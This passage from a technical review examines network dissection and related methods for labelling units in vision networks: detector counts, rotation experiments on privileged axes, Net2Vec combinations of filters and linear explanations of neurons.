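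An experiment with AlexNet comes closer to isolating the effect of width. Bau and colleagues widened conv5 from 256 to 768 units and trained the network on Places365. Its accuracy was about half a percentage point lower than the standard network's, but it had many more detector units and unique detectors. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not add significantly more concepts. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more would not help it classify scenes. Broden's list of concepts could also limit the count.

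The wide network also lacked the fully connected layers that normally follow conv5. The researchers instead averaged each activation map into one number that fed directly into the scene scores. This change may have led units to specialise, so some of the increase might not come from width. A standard-width network with the same change would have shown whether that was the case.

Having more unique detectors in a layer doesn't necessarily make its typical unit easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with people and without a list of concepts. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then decided which of two new images activates it more. The study covered 767 units in nine models, including a GoogLeNet, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-201.

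People chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. No model did better than GoogLeNet, which is second to last in the 2017 ranking. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the newest designs in the study, did worse. Both results can hold because a layer can cover more concepts without its average unit becoming any clearer. "More interpretable" in the 2017 work therefore refers to the variety of concepts a layer covers.

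Testing every unit of GoogLeNet in this way would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) therefore developed an automatic measure in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, and its predictions correlate well with the human results. Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* applies the measure to all units of 835 models.

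### What the network learns to do

Training on scenes produces more unique detectors than training on objects. Bau and colleagues give the order as Places365, then Places205, which has 205 kinds of scene, then ImageNet. People's descriptions of units had already pointed the same way. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech show 151 object units out of 256 for an AlexNet trained on scenes and 59 for one trained on ImageNet. (The 115 units that the 2014 study described as not detecting objects would leave 141 rather than 151, but the difference between the networks is large either way.)

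The usual explanation is that scenes contain many objects, so detecting objects helps a network classify scenes. Measuring with Broden probably exaggerates the difference between scene networks and ImageNet networks, because many of Broden's object labels come from photographs of scenes and it lacks most of the animal species that ImageNet networks learn to distinguish. Units for ten breeds of dog would count as one unique detector, "dog".

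Object detectors can also come from training on sentences. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to help write captions for photographs, using five human captions per photograph, and found many object detectors in its last convolutional layer.

Self-supervised networks learn from tasks whose answers come from the data itself rather than from human labels. Zhou and colleagues examined twelve, almost all versions of AlexNet, trained on tasks such as reassembling a scrambled image, filling in a missing region or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and all had far fewer unique detectors than the supervised networks.

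MIT CSAIL found 48 detector units for 21 concepts in the sound network. At least eight of the units match the texture "banded". Two others match cars and two match heads, which makes sense for a network that has to associate sights with sounds. Two other networks learned from the movement of a camera. MIT CSAIL found 60 detector units in one of them, more than in the sound network, but for only 16 concepts. At least ten of those units match the texture "lined". MIT CSAIL's results page lists 37 units for 13 concepts in the other network, and nine of those units match "veined".

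A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour units. This seems to be because its input contains no colour for units to respond to. Bau and colleagues instead take it as a sign that units represent the concepts a task requires, but this task requires the network to produce colour. The network did have many texture units, which could help it decide, for instance, that a grassy area should be green.

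### Training conditions

Bau and colleagues also followed a single AlexNet as it learned to classify the scenes of Places205. Object and part detectors began to appear in conv5 after about 10,000 iterations. Each iteration adjusts the weights using 256 images, so the network had processed about 2.6 million images by then, or roughly one pass through the training set. Training the standard version took 300,000 iterations, and the researchers continued well beyond that.

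| Iteration | Detector units in conv5 | Unique detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 12,164 | 88 | 29 |
| 1,200,818 | 102 | 64 |
| 2,400,818 | 99 | 61 |

The early counts come from MIT CSAIL's *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, and the last from its *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. Between the first two snapshots, the network gained only 14 detector units, but the number of concepts more than doubled. Much of the change was in which concepts the units matched. Ten units matched grass and nine matched sky at iteration 12,164, but only six matched grass at iteration 1,200,818. A further doubling of the training time made almost no difference.

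The labels of individual units changed during training. Zhou and colleagues describe two units that first matched roads; one later became a car detector and the other an airplane detector. Cars are usually on roads and airplanes are often on runways, so the units may have detected the surroundings first and then the object itself. Another unit already matched snowy mountains at iteration 2,446. The researchers found no sign that conv5 units go through a stage of detecting textures or materials before they detect objects.

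The counts barely depend on the random initial weights. Three more networks trained from different initial weights all reached an accuracy of about 50.0% and had similar numbers of detector units and unique detectors. This matters because most comparisons in this area use only one network of each kind.

Dropout had a larger effect. It switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. A network trained without it had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, and its accuracy was 49.2%. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, raised accuracy slightly to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of detectors.

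Zhou and colleagues also retrained finished networks on a different task. When an AlexNet trained on ImageNet learned to classify scenes, 139 of its 256 conv5 units kept their labels. In the opposite direction, 135 did. One unit that had matched white dogs became a waterfall detector after being labelled "white" and "crystalline" along the way. Of the 117 units that changed in the switch to scenes, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with a similar colour. Retraining seems to reuse the visual patterns that units already respond to. Some label changes may exaggerate how much the units changed, because a unit that matches two concepts about equally well can switch labels after a very small change in its weights.

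### Detectors and accuracy on a new task

If detectors are useful building blocks, networks with more of them might do better on tasks they were not trained for. To test this, Bau and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise forty human actions, such as fishing and gardening, from the activations of each network's last convolutional layer. Networks with more unique object detectors tended to be more accurate.

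The most accurate network, a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, was an exception because it has fewer unique object detectors than the same design trained on Places365. Bau and colleagues suggest that the detectors also have to suit the new task. Later tests by Zhou and colleagues support this, since networks trained on scenes did better on other scene datasets, and networks trained on ImageNet did better on an object dataset.

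The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because the supervised and self-supervised networks form two separate clusters, with the supervised ones ahead in both detectors and accuracy. Two such clusters produce a positive correlation even if the number of detectors and accuracy are unrelated within each cluster. Labelled training data could increase both the number of detectors and accuracy.

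### Transformers and newer self-supervised networks

All these rankings cover convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2017. Many vision models are now transformers, which represent each patch of an image by a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, each token can take in information from all the others, so the activity at one patch may depend on something elsewhere in the image. Comparing the active patches with a mask is therefore risky.

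*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) illustrates the problem using a related method that finds concepts in a whole layer. The method's maps picked out parts of objects on convolutional networks. On a transformer, they looked more like maps of edges or generally important areas, and deleting the concepts had almost no effect on the output.

Network dissection can still work on a transformer. Yan and colleagues did this by placing each token's values back at the position of its patch, but they measured how stable the labels were and did not count detectors. There seems to be no published IoU-based detector count for transformers to compare with the 2017 counts. More recently, *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) used the method to name learned combinations of units instead of single units.

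The closest equivalent for transformers uses CLIP-Dissect, which needs no masks. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) labelled all 768 output units in each of the twelve layers of four vision transformers. It kept only labels that scored above their layer's average, which left about 310 to 330 units per layer. Early layers had fewer than 100 different concepts, and late layers had about twice as many. In the first layer of one model, 19 units had the label "green", whereas labels in late layers rarely appeared more than twice.

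Colours dominated the first layers and had almost disappeared by the last, while objects, animals and plants became more common. A ResNet-50 showed much the same pattern. The pattern is more informative for transformers than for convolutional networks, because even a transformer's first layer has access to the whole image, so the architecture doesn't require it to start with colours.

Three of the four transformers learned without category labels, and the differences between them complicate the 2017 result on self-supervision. The masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, resembled the older self-supervised networks: it had the fewest different concepts, and textures made up almost half of its labelled units in the middle layers. DINOv2, which learned from 142 million unlabelled images, had a very high share of units for animals, plants and other natural things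 in its late layers, and its share of object units rose steeply in the last layer. CLIP learned from captions, and about a quarter of its labelled late-layer units were for activities. A lack of object detectors therefore seems to depend on the training task rather than on self-supervision in general.

These figures cannot show which model has the most interpretable units, because setting the cutoff at each layer's average keeps a similar number of units in every model. Dorszewski and colleagues note that with one fixed cutoff for all models, DINOv2 would have more concepts than the others.

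## Testing whether single units are special directions

Network dissection labels units one at a time, which makes sense only if single units are better candidates for a label than other combinations of the same activations. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most strongly activate a single unit with those that most strongly activate a random weighted sum of units, and found the two sets equally meaningful. If so, we learn little about a unit by calling it a "lamp detector", because we could label a random weighted sum just as easily.

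Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye, without labelled concepts or counts. In 2017, Bau and colleagues used network dissection to measure whether single units are special directions.

### Rotating a layer

The 256 units of AlexNet's conv5 layer produce 256 numbers at each position. These numbers form a vector in a 256-dimensional space, where each unit is one axis. A weighted sum of units corresponds to another direction in the same space.

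Bau and colleagues drew a random rotation Q, which is a 256 by 256 table of weights. They filled the table with random numbers and adjusted them until every row had length 1 and stood at right angles to all the others. They then multiplied the activation vector f(x) by Q at every position, which gave 256 new maps:

r_j = Σₖ Q_jk · f_k(x)

Each new map is a weighted sum of all 256 original maps. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is only about 1/16 and no single unit dominates.

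The researchers ran network dissection on the new maps as if they were units, and the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. If most directions matched some concept, the rotation would have changed which concepts appeared but not how many.

"Network Dissection" also tested partial rotations, written Q^α. A rotation in 256 dimensions consists of rotations in 128 separate planes, each by its own angle, and Q^α multiplies all these angles by α. At α = 0 the units are unchanged, and at α = 1 the rotation is complete. The number of distinct concepts matched by individual units fell as α increased.

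The rotation does not destroy any information. If g stands for all the layers after conv5, the original network computes g(f(x)). A second network could take in the rotated activations and first undo the rotation, using the transpose Qᵀ:

g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

The network with the rotated layer gives the same output as the original for every image, so its accuracy is identical, but that layer has only a fifth as many unique detectors. Bau and colleagues concluded that interpretability cannot be determined from accuracy and has to be measured separately.

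This second network first recovers the original units, so Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network could learn to use rotated activations. They froze an AlexNet up to the pooling step after conv5, rotated the output, and retrained the later layers from scratch. The network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained it without the rotation. We should expect this because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums, and its weights can learn to include the reverse rotation. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

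### What the fall in detectors shows

Random directions match Broden's concepts much less often than units do. This contradicts the 2013 claim, at least for labelled concepts. Zhou and colleagues also compared the best unit for each of five concepts with the best direction from a rotated layer, and one of these examples suggests why the two studies disagreed. For most of the concepts, the unit had a higher IoU and the images that most activated it were more consistent. For heads, the images that most activated the rotated direction also looked very consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower. Anyone who looked only at those images would have thought the direction was a good head detector.

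Units also differ from random directions in how the network uses them. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single units and random directions from classifiers and compared the damage. Removing a unit tended to harm recognition of particular categories more than removing a random direction did.

None of this shows that units are the best directions. Suppose a network represents beds along the direction that weights two units equally. Each unit has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to that direction, while the best of 256 randomly rotated directions would typically reach only about 0.2. The units would easily beat the random directions, even though neither unit is the direction the network uses. Researchers have to search for that direction, for example by training weighted combinations of filters.

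The experiment also doesn't show that each concept has its own unit. A concept counts even if the unit that matches it is only one of several that represent it, and the network may represent concepts that no unit matches.

### Why the activation function can favour units

In a network that only takes weighted sums, no axes are special. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) illustrates this with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂. If O rotates the first layer's output, replacing W₂ with W₂O⁻¹ reverses the rotation, since W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x. The network's output is the same either way, so it gives training no basis for favoring one set of axes over another.

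Real networks also apply an activation function to each unit separately. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Take two units with the values 3 and −1, which ReLU turns into 3 and 0. If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees first, the values become 2.83 and 1.41. Both are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them, and rotating back gives 3 and −1 again. The result therefore depends on the axes along which ReLU acts, which are the units. A network can make use of this. If a unit's value is positive for lamps and negative for everything else, ReLU keeps the values for lamps and replaces the others with zero.

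Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, showed that the only invertible linear changes before ReLU with an equivalent linear change after it are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. They tested this on a small image classifier by changing the values just before a ReLU, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the rest. A random rotation reduced accuracy significantly more than random reordering and rescaling did. Zhou and colleagues lost almost no accuracy in their retraining experiment because they rotated the activations after ReLU, where the next layer can still undo the rotation.

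An activation function makes concepts more likely to line up with units but does not guarantee that they will. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls the axes of such units a "privileged basis" and notes that features often do not align with them.

Godfrey and colleagues also repeated the rotation experiment with network dissection on three networks trained on ImageNet. In an ordinary ResNet-50, each block of layers adds its result to its input and then applies ReLU. Rotating this output lowered the share of units that counted as detectors, as it had in AlexNet. They then trained a ResNet-50 without the final ReLU in each block. This network classified 76.1% of images correctly, and rotation did not lower its share of detectors. In a ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function at this point, rotation raised the share.

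The two ResNets make a good comparison because they have nearly the same design. However, the networks without the final activation function had far fewer detectors before rotation, so rotation could remove fewer. The rise in the ConvNeXt is harder to explain. A few units may carry strong signals, which the rotation spreads over many mixtures. That would increase the number of detectors without adding new concepts.

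In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested the same idea by training autoencoders, networks that compress images and then reconstruct them, with activation functions that act along directions other than the units. After training, the activations clustered around these new directions rather than around the units. This is direct evidence that the activation function determines the preferred axes, but the networks were tiny, and clustering around an axis does not mean that the axis matches a concept a person could name.

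The preferred axes may also help a network do its task. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 small image classifiers either to match the axes of a reference network or to avoid them. The networks trained to match were more accurate at every layer tested, and the gap was wider for deeper layers. Part of this advantage could come from the reference network, because a network that copies its units also learns something about the task from it.

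### Does batch normalisation rotate the axes?

Batch normalisation reduced the number of detectors in Bau and colleagues' AlexNet. They suggested that it evens out differences in scale between units, so the network can easily rotate its axes during training. The effect would resemble that of their random rotations. They offered this explanation as an intuition, and Zhou and colleagues repeated it in the longer version of the work without testing it.

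No later study seems to have tested directly whether batch normalisation rotates the representation. *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (2021) treats the loss of interpretability as known and partly reverses the normalisation in its own calculations. The 2018 study of removed units comes closest to a test. With batch normalisation, it found that removing a single unit harmed recognition of any one scene less, so each unit carried less information about particular scenes. A rotation would have this effect, but so would anything else that spreads information across units.

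There are reasons to doubt the conjecture. Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) explain in *Understanding Batch Normalization* that batch normalisation keeps activations at a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. In a convolutional network it does this for each unit separately, so it leaves the correlations between units in place. A ReLU usually follows, so the unit axes remain special. ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation throughout, yet it lost detectors when Godfrey and colleagues rotated it. If batch normalisation had scrambled the axes as thoroughly as a random rotation, another rotation should have made no difference. A partial rotation during training is still possible.

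A direct test would be to train matching networks with and without batch normalisation, then search the batch-normalised network for a rotation that restores the missing detectors. Such a rotation should exist if training had merely rotated the concepts away from the units. Both networks should use the same learning rate, because Bjorck and colleagues found that batch normalisation helps mainly by allowing larger learning rates, which might also affect the number of detectors.

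An operation on single units does not necessarily make them easier to label. In the 2018 study, Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to conv5, randomly switching off half of its units in each training step, and the finished layer had far fewer detectors. Presumably a network can't rely on one unit to detect lamps if that unit is missing half the time. In the 2017 comparison, dropout was associated with more object detectors, but it affected only later layers.

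### Do separately trained networks share axes?

If training favours particular axes, different networks might end up with similar units. Researchers can check this without a list of concepts. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared convolutional networks with different starting weights, architectures and training images, and found that their units matched better than chance. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) also found consistent axes between networks with different training objectives, and between networks and brains.

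The agreement is only partial. Brown and colleagues found that even wide networks did not arrive at the same axes when they differed only in their random starting weights. The axes became more similar when the networks shared a few identical, frozen early layers.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that under certain conditions networks must share axes. Suppose a linear map converts one network's values into the other's at two adjacent layers. Wherever a unit's input crosses zero, ReLU produces a kink in the next layer's values, and a linear map cannot remove it. Each kink in one network must therefore have a counterpart in the other, so their units must match, apart from their order and scale. This applies only to units whose input crosses zero on the data and whose output the next layer uses. Yamins and Nayebi argue that harder tasks leave fewer unused units and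 so produce more shared axes. The theorem does not imply that people have words for what the shared units respond to.

Few studies compare units with both random and learned rotations. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) does so for language models. De Varda and colleagues matched each unit of one model with the most similar unit of another, using the models' responses to 627 sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 for the original units and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the original units scored higher in all 12 comparisons. They also trained rotations to make the match as close as possible, and the resulting directions matched much better than the original units. Units also matched linguistic features, such as grammatical correctness, better than random directions did, but not as well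 as learned directions.

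## Measuring how many filters a concept needs

AlexNet's last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 units, and Broden has 1,197 concepts, so there aren't enough units for every concept to have its own. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue in *Net2Vec* that a network that interprets complex scenes probably needs to encode far more concepts than a layer has units, so it has to represent at least some of them by combinations of units. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) notes that if there are more independent concepts than units, the concepts' directions can't all be at right angles to each other. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) adds that a system with a separate unit for everything would probably handle new but related inputs badly.

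Combinations of units easily make up for the shortage, since 256 units form 32,640 pairs. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) derives a general limit of this kind for sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations so that only a few units are active at a time. It also points out that two different sets of units may respond to the same things.

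The counting argument doesn't show how many concepts a particular network represents. An AlexNet trained on ImageNet's objects may not need many of Broden's materials, and the concepts it does need could still have one unit each. Experiments are needed to test whether they do.

### Early counts for objects and parts

In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014), Agrawal, Girshick and Malik looked for "grandmother cells" in conv5 of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. A grandmother cell for cats would respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else. They reduced each activation map to its highest value and measured how well each unit separated one of 20 object classes from the others. Only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a unit that came close to being a grandmother cell.

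They then trained a linear classifier for each class on all 256 units, ranked the units by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on only the top-ranked ones.

| Class | Units needed for 50% of full performance | Units needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Bus | 10 | 40 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Most classes needed roughly 30 to 40 units to reach 90%. Fewer might be enough, because Agrawal and colleagues didn't search for the smallest set that works. They also tested only certain sizes, going from 50 units straight to 80 and then 100.

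In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016), Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari did search for sets of units that detect parts well, using 105 object parts such as wheels and ears. To make the task as easy as they could for the network, an AlexNet trained to detect objects, they cropped each image to a single object and used images from the network's own training set. They also trained a regression to turn each peak of an activation map into a box that fits the part, and the units did far worse without it. A genetic algorithm then tried sets of units, keeping and recombining the best ones. A set's detections were all the detections of its members.

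They scored the results by average precision. In conv5, the best single unit for each part averaged 19.0%, and the sets found by the algorithm averaged 24.2% with about 19 units each. Taking the same number of individually best units gave only 18.8%, because those units often responded to the same views of a part and added false alarms. Using all 256 units gave 9.2%.

The benefit varied a lot between parts. For a person's head, the algorithm chose a single unit, which scored 58.2%. For a cow's head, it chose 34 units, and the score rose from 24.6% to 41.7%. Even when the algorithm could combine units, only 34 of the 105 parts exceeded 30%, the level at which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as represented. The gains also slightly overstate the benefit of combining units, because the algorithm could choose a single unit and so could hardly do worse than the best one.

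### Net2Vec: one weight per unit

Pooling detections is a crude way to combine units, because a unit can add detections but can't cancel false ones. Fong and Vedaldi used weighted sums instead, in which a unit can also count against a concept. They learned one weight per unit for each Broden concept, without changing the trained network, which was usually an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

With T_k as unit k's usual activation threshold, the mask for an image x is

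M(x; w) = σ( Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here Aₖ(x) is the unit's activation map, and 1[…] is 1 where the unit is active and 0 elsewhere. At each position, the formula adds up the weights of the active units. The sigmoid σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The position counts as part of the concept if this number exceeds ½, which happens whenever the sum is positive.

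Suppose the combination for "dog" gives a weight of 2 to a unit that responds to snouts, 1 to a unit for fur and −1.5 to a unit for cats' faces. Where the snout and fur units are active, the sum is 3 and the sigmoid gives 0.95, so the position counts as dog. Where the fur and cat units are active, the sum is −0.5 and the sigmoid gives 0.38, so it doesn't.

A single unit is the special case where one weight is 1 and all others are 0. The sigmoid then gives 0.73 where the unit is active and exactly ½ elsewhere, so the final mask is the unit's own mask. This allows a direct comparison between the best unit and the best combination.

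Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights by comparing masks with labels pixel by pixel. Most concepts cover only a small part of an image, so they gave the concept's pixels more influence. If dogs cover 20% of the pixels, each dog pixel counts four times as much as a background pixel. They also chose the best single unit for each concept on the same training images. They then computed the IoU of the weighted combination and the single unit on held-out images for the 682 concepts that have pixel labels.

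These scores can't be compared with those from network dissection, because Fong and Vedaldi used only images that contain the concept. If a combination of filters for "dog" is also active on every cat, for example, the cats in images without dogs don't lower its score.

In a second task, the researchers predicted only whether an image contains a concept. They averaged each activation map into one number, without any threshold, and took a weighted sum of the averages plus a constant. This task also included images without the concept, and it covered 1,189 concepts, including scenes and textures.

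### How many units are enough?

The table shows how often the learned combination did at least as well as the best single unit.

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Combinations helped even with simple concepts, scoring up to four times as high as the best unit for some colours. Their advantage shrank in deeper layers for segmentation but not for classification. The decline is therefore more likely to come from the coarser maps in deep layers than from deep units representing whole concepts more often.

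To find out how many units a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the units with the largest weights and learned new weights for those. In conv5, segmentation scores peaked at 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification needed more units for most categories, with scores levelling off at around 50, though scenes came close to their best result with about 15.

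With more than 8 units, the segmentation scores for parts and materials fell. Extra units can't make the best possible combination worse, since their weights could be zero. The fall must therefore come from the training, which Fong and Vedaldi suggest becomes less stable with more weights to learn. So the peaks show how many units this training procedure can use with the available labels, and the network may spread a concept over more units than that.

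The activation threshold also inflates some of these numbers. A unit that is active at only 0.5% of positions can't outline a common colour alone, so the combination needs many units to cover enough of the image. This probably explains much of the 128 figure. The classification task has no threshold, so its results are better evidence that concepts are spread over several units.

Fong and Vedaldi repeated the experiments with other networks. Combinations of units scored two to four times as high as single units in networks trained with labels, and five to six times as high in self-supervised ones. The low detector counts of self-supervised networks therefore leave out some concepts that are present in combinations. Even so, a ratio can be large simply because the single units score badly.

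Map resolution affected the comparison between architectures. GoogLeNet's last layer, which has 7-by-7 maps, did worse than VGG-16's, which has 14-by-14 maps. An earlier GoogLeNet layer with 14-by-14 maps did better than VGG-16. Rankings that compare only last layers can therefore partly reflect map size.

### Rare and small concepts

In conv5, the best single unit beat the combination for about a quarter of the concepts in segmentation and an eighth in classification. A perfectly trained combination could never lose on the training images, because it could always copy the best unit. But most of the concepts where it lost had only 10 to 100 training images, too few to learn so many weights, so the weights fitted accidents of those images. Choosing one unit out of 256 is much simpler and less likely to go wrong. In classification, 103 of the 133 failures had at most 20 images with the concept,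 and all but one had fewer than 100.

The other failures in segmentation were for objects that cover less than 1% of an image on average, which is fewer than two positions on a 13 by 13 map. The weighting makes the few pixels of such an object count very heavily, so training becomes unstable.

The method's success depends on the labels as well as the network, so a researcher with twenty pictures of a rare concept may do better with a single unit, even if the network spreads the concept over many.

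### Dogs that the dog unit misses

Network dissection adds up pixels from all images before calculating a unit's IoU, which hides how the score varies between images. Suppose ten photographs each show a dog that covers 100 pixels. One unit covers three of the dogs exactly and is inactive on the other seven. Another covers 30 pixels of every dog. Both have an IoU of 300/1,000, or 0.3.

Fong and Vedaldi therefore also calculated the IoU separately for each image:

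IoU(x, c) = |M(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / |M(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The best "dog" unit and the best "train" unit scored exactly zero on many images that contain the concept, often because the unit didn't reach its activation threshold anywhere in the picture.

Net2Vec proposes a fairer way to illustrate a unit than showing its strongest responses: sort the images with a score above zero from worst to best, then show one from each tenth of the range. For "dog" and "airplane", the masks from the learned combinations made sense in most of these images, even near the low end, while those from single units made sense only at higher scores. This selection still favors the single units because it leaves out the images that scored zero.

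### Units shared between concepts

A unit can also serve several concepts. Fong and Vedaldi counted how many concepts each unit was the best match for. In conv1, about 15% of the units were the best match for at least 20 concepts in segmentation and at least 30 in classification. If the concepts had been spread evenly, each unit would have had 10.7 in segmentation and 18.6 in classification. In almost every layer, many units weren't the best match for any concept.

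Some concepts must share a best unit when there are more concepts than units. A concept's best unit may also be a poor match, because every concept has one, even in a layer that barely represents it. The examples from later layers are more informative. Unit 66 in conv5 responds to sheep, horses and cows, and the outlines suggest that it detects the torsos of farm animals. Such a unit may respond to a single concept that Broden doesn't label.

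Agrawal and colleagues had found object classes sharing fewer units. They compared the 50 most useful units for each class and found little overlap, though related classes were more likely to share units. The two results are consistent if units are shared mostly by concepts that look alike.

Single-unit scores are a rough guide to which units matter in a combination. For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi compared every unit's IoU with its learned weight, counting negative weights as zero. The two were significantly correlated for 47% of concepts in conv1 and 82% in conv5. However, with 256 units, a correlation of about 0.16 is significant at the level they used, so a significant correlation can still be weak. The comparison also doesn't measure how much units with negative weights matter, though these units help by ruling a concept out.

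### Concepts as vectors

The weights for a concept form a vector with one entry per unit, so researchers can compare concepts by the angle between their vectors. In segmentation, the nearest concepts to "dog" were "cat", with a cosine similarity of 0.81, and "horse", with 0.73. In classification, they were "muzzle" and "paw". The difference probably comes from the training images. The segmentation weights for dogs only had to separate dogs from their surroundings, so they could also pick out cats without hurting performance. In classification, anything that tends to appear in the same picture as a dog helps predict that a dog is present.

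Fong and Vedaldi also added and subtracted vectors. "Grass" minus "green" plus "blue" was closest to "sky", a sensible result. But the similarity was only 0.17, and the closest of several hundred random vectors with the same number of components would be about as similar. The neighbours of "dog" are much stronger evidence that the vectors capture visual similarity.

### Is the combination part of the network?

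A learned combination shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but the network may not use the information in that form, or at all. Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights using labels that the network never had. The combination can include any unit that helps locate dogs in Broden, such as units for grass or carpets, even if no later layer combines these units in the same way.

The next layer also starts by taking weighted sums, so it could use the "dog" combination. This is also why AlexNet could still learn to classify scenes from randomly rotated activations. But the layer could use countless other combinations just as easily, so its ability to use this one is hardly evidence that it does.

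The same objection applies to labels for single units, since a unit can match a concept without affecting the output. But single units have the advantage that the network computes each one as a separate value, and nobody fitted the unit's weights to the concept. Some evidence also suggests that networks rely on units with recognisable meanings. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that networks recognise each class of object mainly through about nine units. People could match 40% of these to a part of the object, compared with 7% of all units.

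To show that a network uses a combination of filters, researchers have to change the activations along the combination's direction and observe the output. TCAV does this on a small scale by calculating whether a class's score would rise if the activations moved slightly towards the concept. Researchers could also learn combinations for an untrained network with random weights. If those combinations detect a concept equally well, the trained network's result for that concept is little evidence of what training produced.

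### One concept, several vectors

A single vector per concept may also be too simple. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, learned a vector for each image that separates the concept from the background in that image. They then grouped similar vectors and examined which images fell into each group.

In two object detectors, the vectors for "car" formed separate groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. In four classifiers, they formed only the near and middle-distance groups, possibly because ImageNet's photographs mostly show objects close up. The vectors for cars, trucks and buses overlapped, partly because of labelling errors and partly because the label "truck" covered everything from vans to articulated lorries. Across the tests, more than a fifth of the vectors' nearest neighbours belonged to a different concept.

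The average vector of each group outlined objects about as well as Net2Vec or slightly better. The comparison favored the group averages, because Mikriukov and colleagues used whichever group fitted an image best. Averaging all the vectors for a concept gave worse results than Net2Vec and about the same as Net2Vec limited to 16 units. So 16 units, which were enough for objects in AlexNet, seem too few in these newer networks.

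Single units gave the poorest outlines in an EfficientNet, a newer convolutional network, but this test put them at a disadvantage because it counted a unit as active wherever its activation was above zero, instead of only at the strongest 0.5% of positions.

The vectors for individual images also depend on the background. A search for images with vectors similar to that of a cat next to a monitor mostly returned other cats next to monitors or laptops. This is useful for finding similar scenes, but a vector for "cat" may partly describe the cat's surroundings.

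*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) handles variation within a concept by learning groups of features that become active together. The overall strength of a group indicates that the concept is present, and the pattern within the group indicates the variant. Near and distant cars could then share a group without being reduced to one direction.

### Describing a unit as a sum of concepts

Net2Vec predicts a concept from many units. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng instead predict a unit's activation from several concepts. They estimate how likely each concept is to be present in each image, using either existing labels or SigLIP. They then search for up to ten concepts whose weighted sum best predicts the unit's activation over all images, including those where it responds weakly.

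For one unit in a late layer of a ResNet-50, the sum begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. Snow and skiing activate the unit most strongly, but dogs and similar animals also activate it to a lesser degree. Methods that use only the strongest activations miss these animals.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the descriptions by predicting activations for new images and correlating the predictions with the real values.

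| Method | ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | ResNet-18, trained on scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Linear explanations, from labels | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Linear explanations, from SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.44 |

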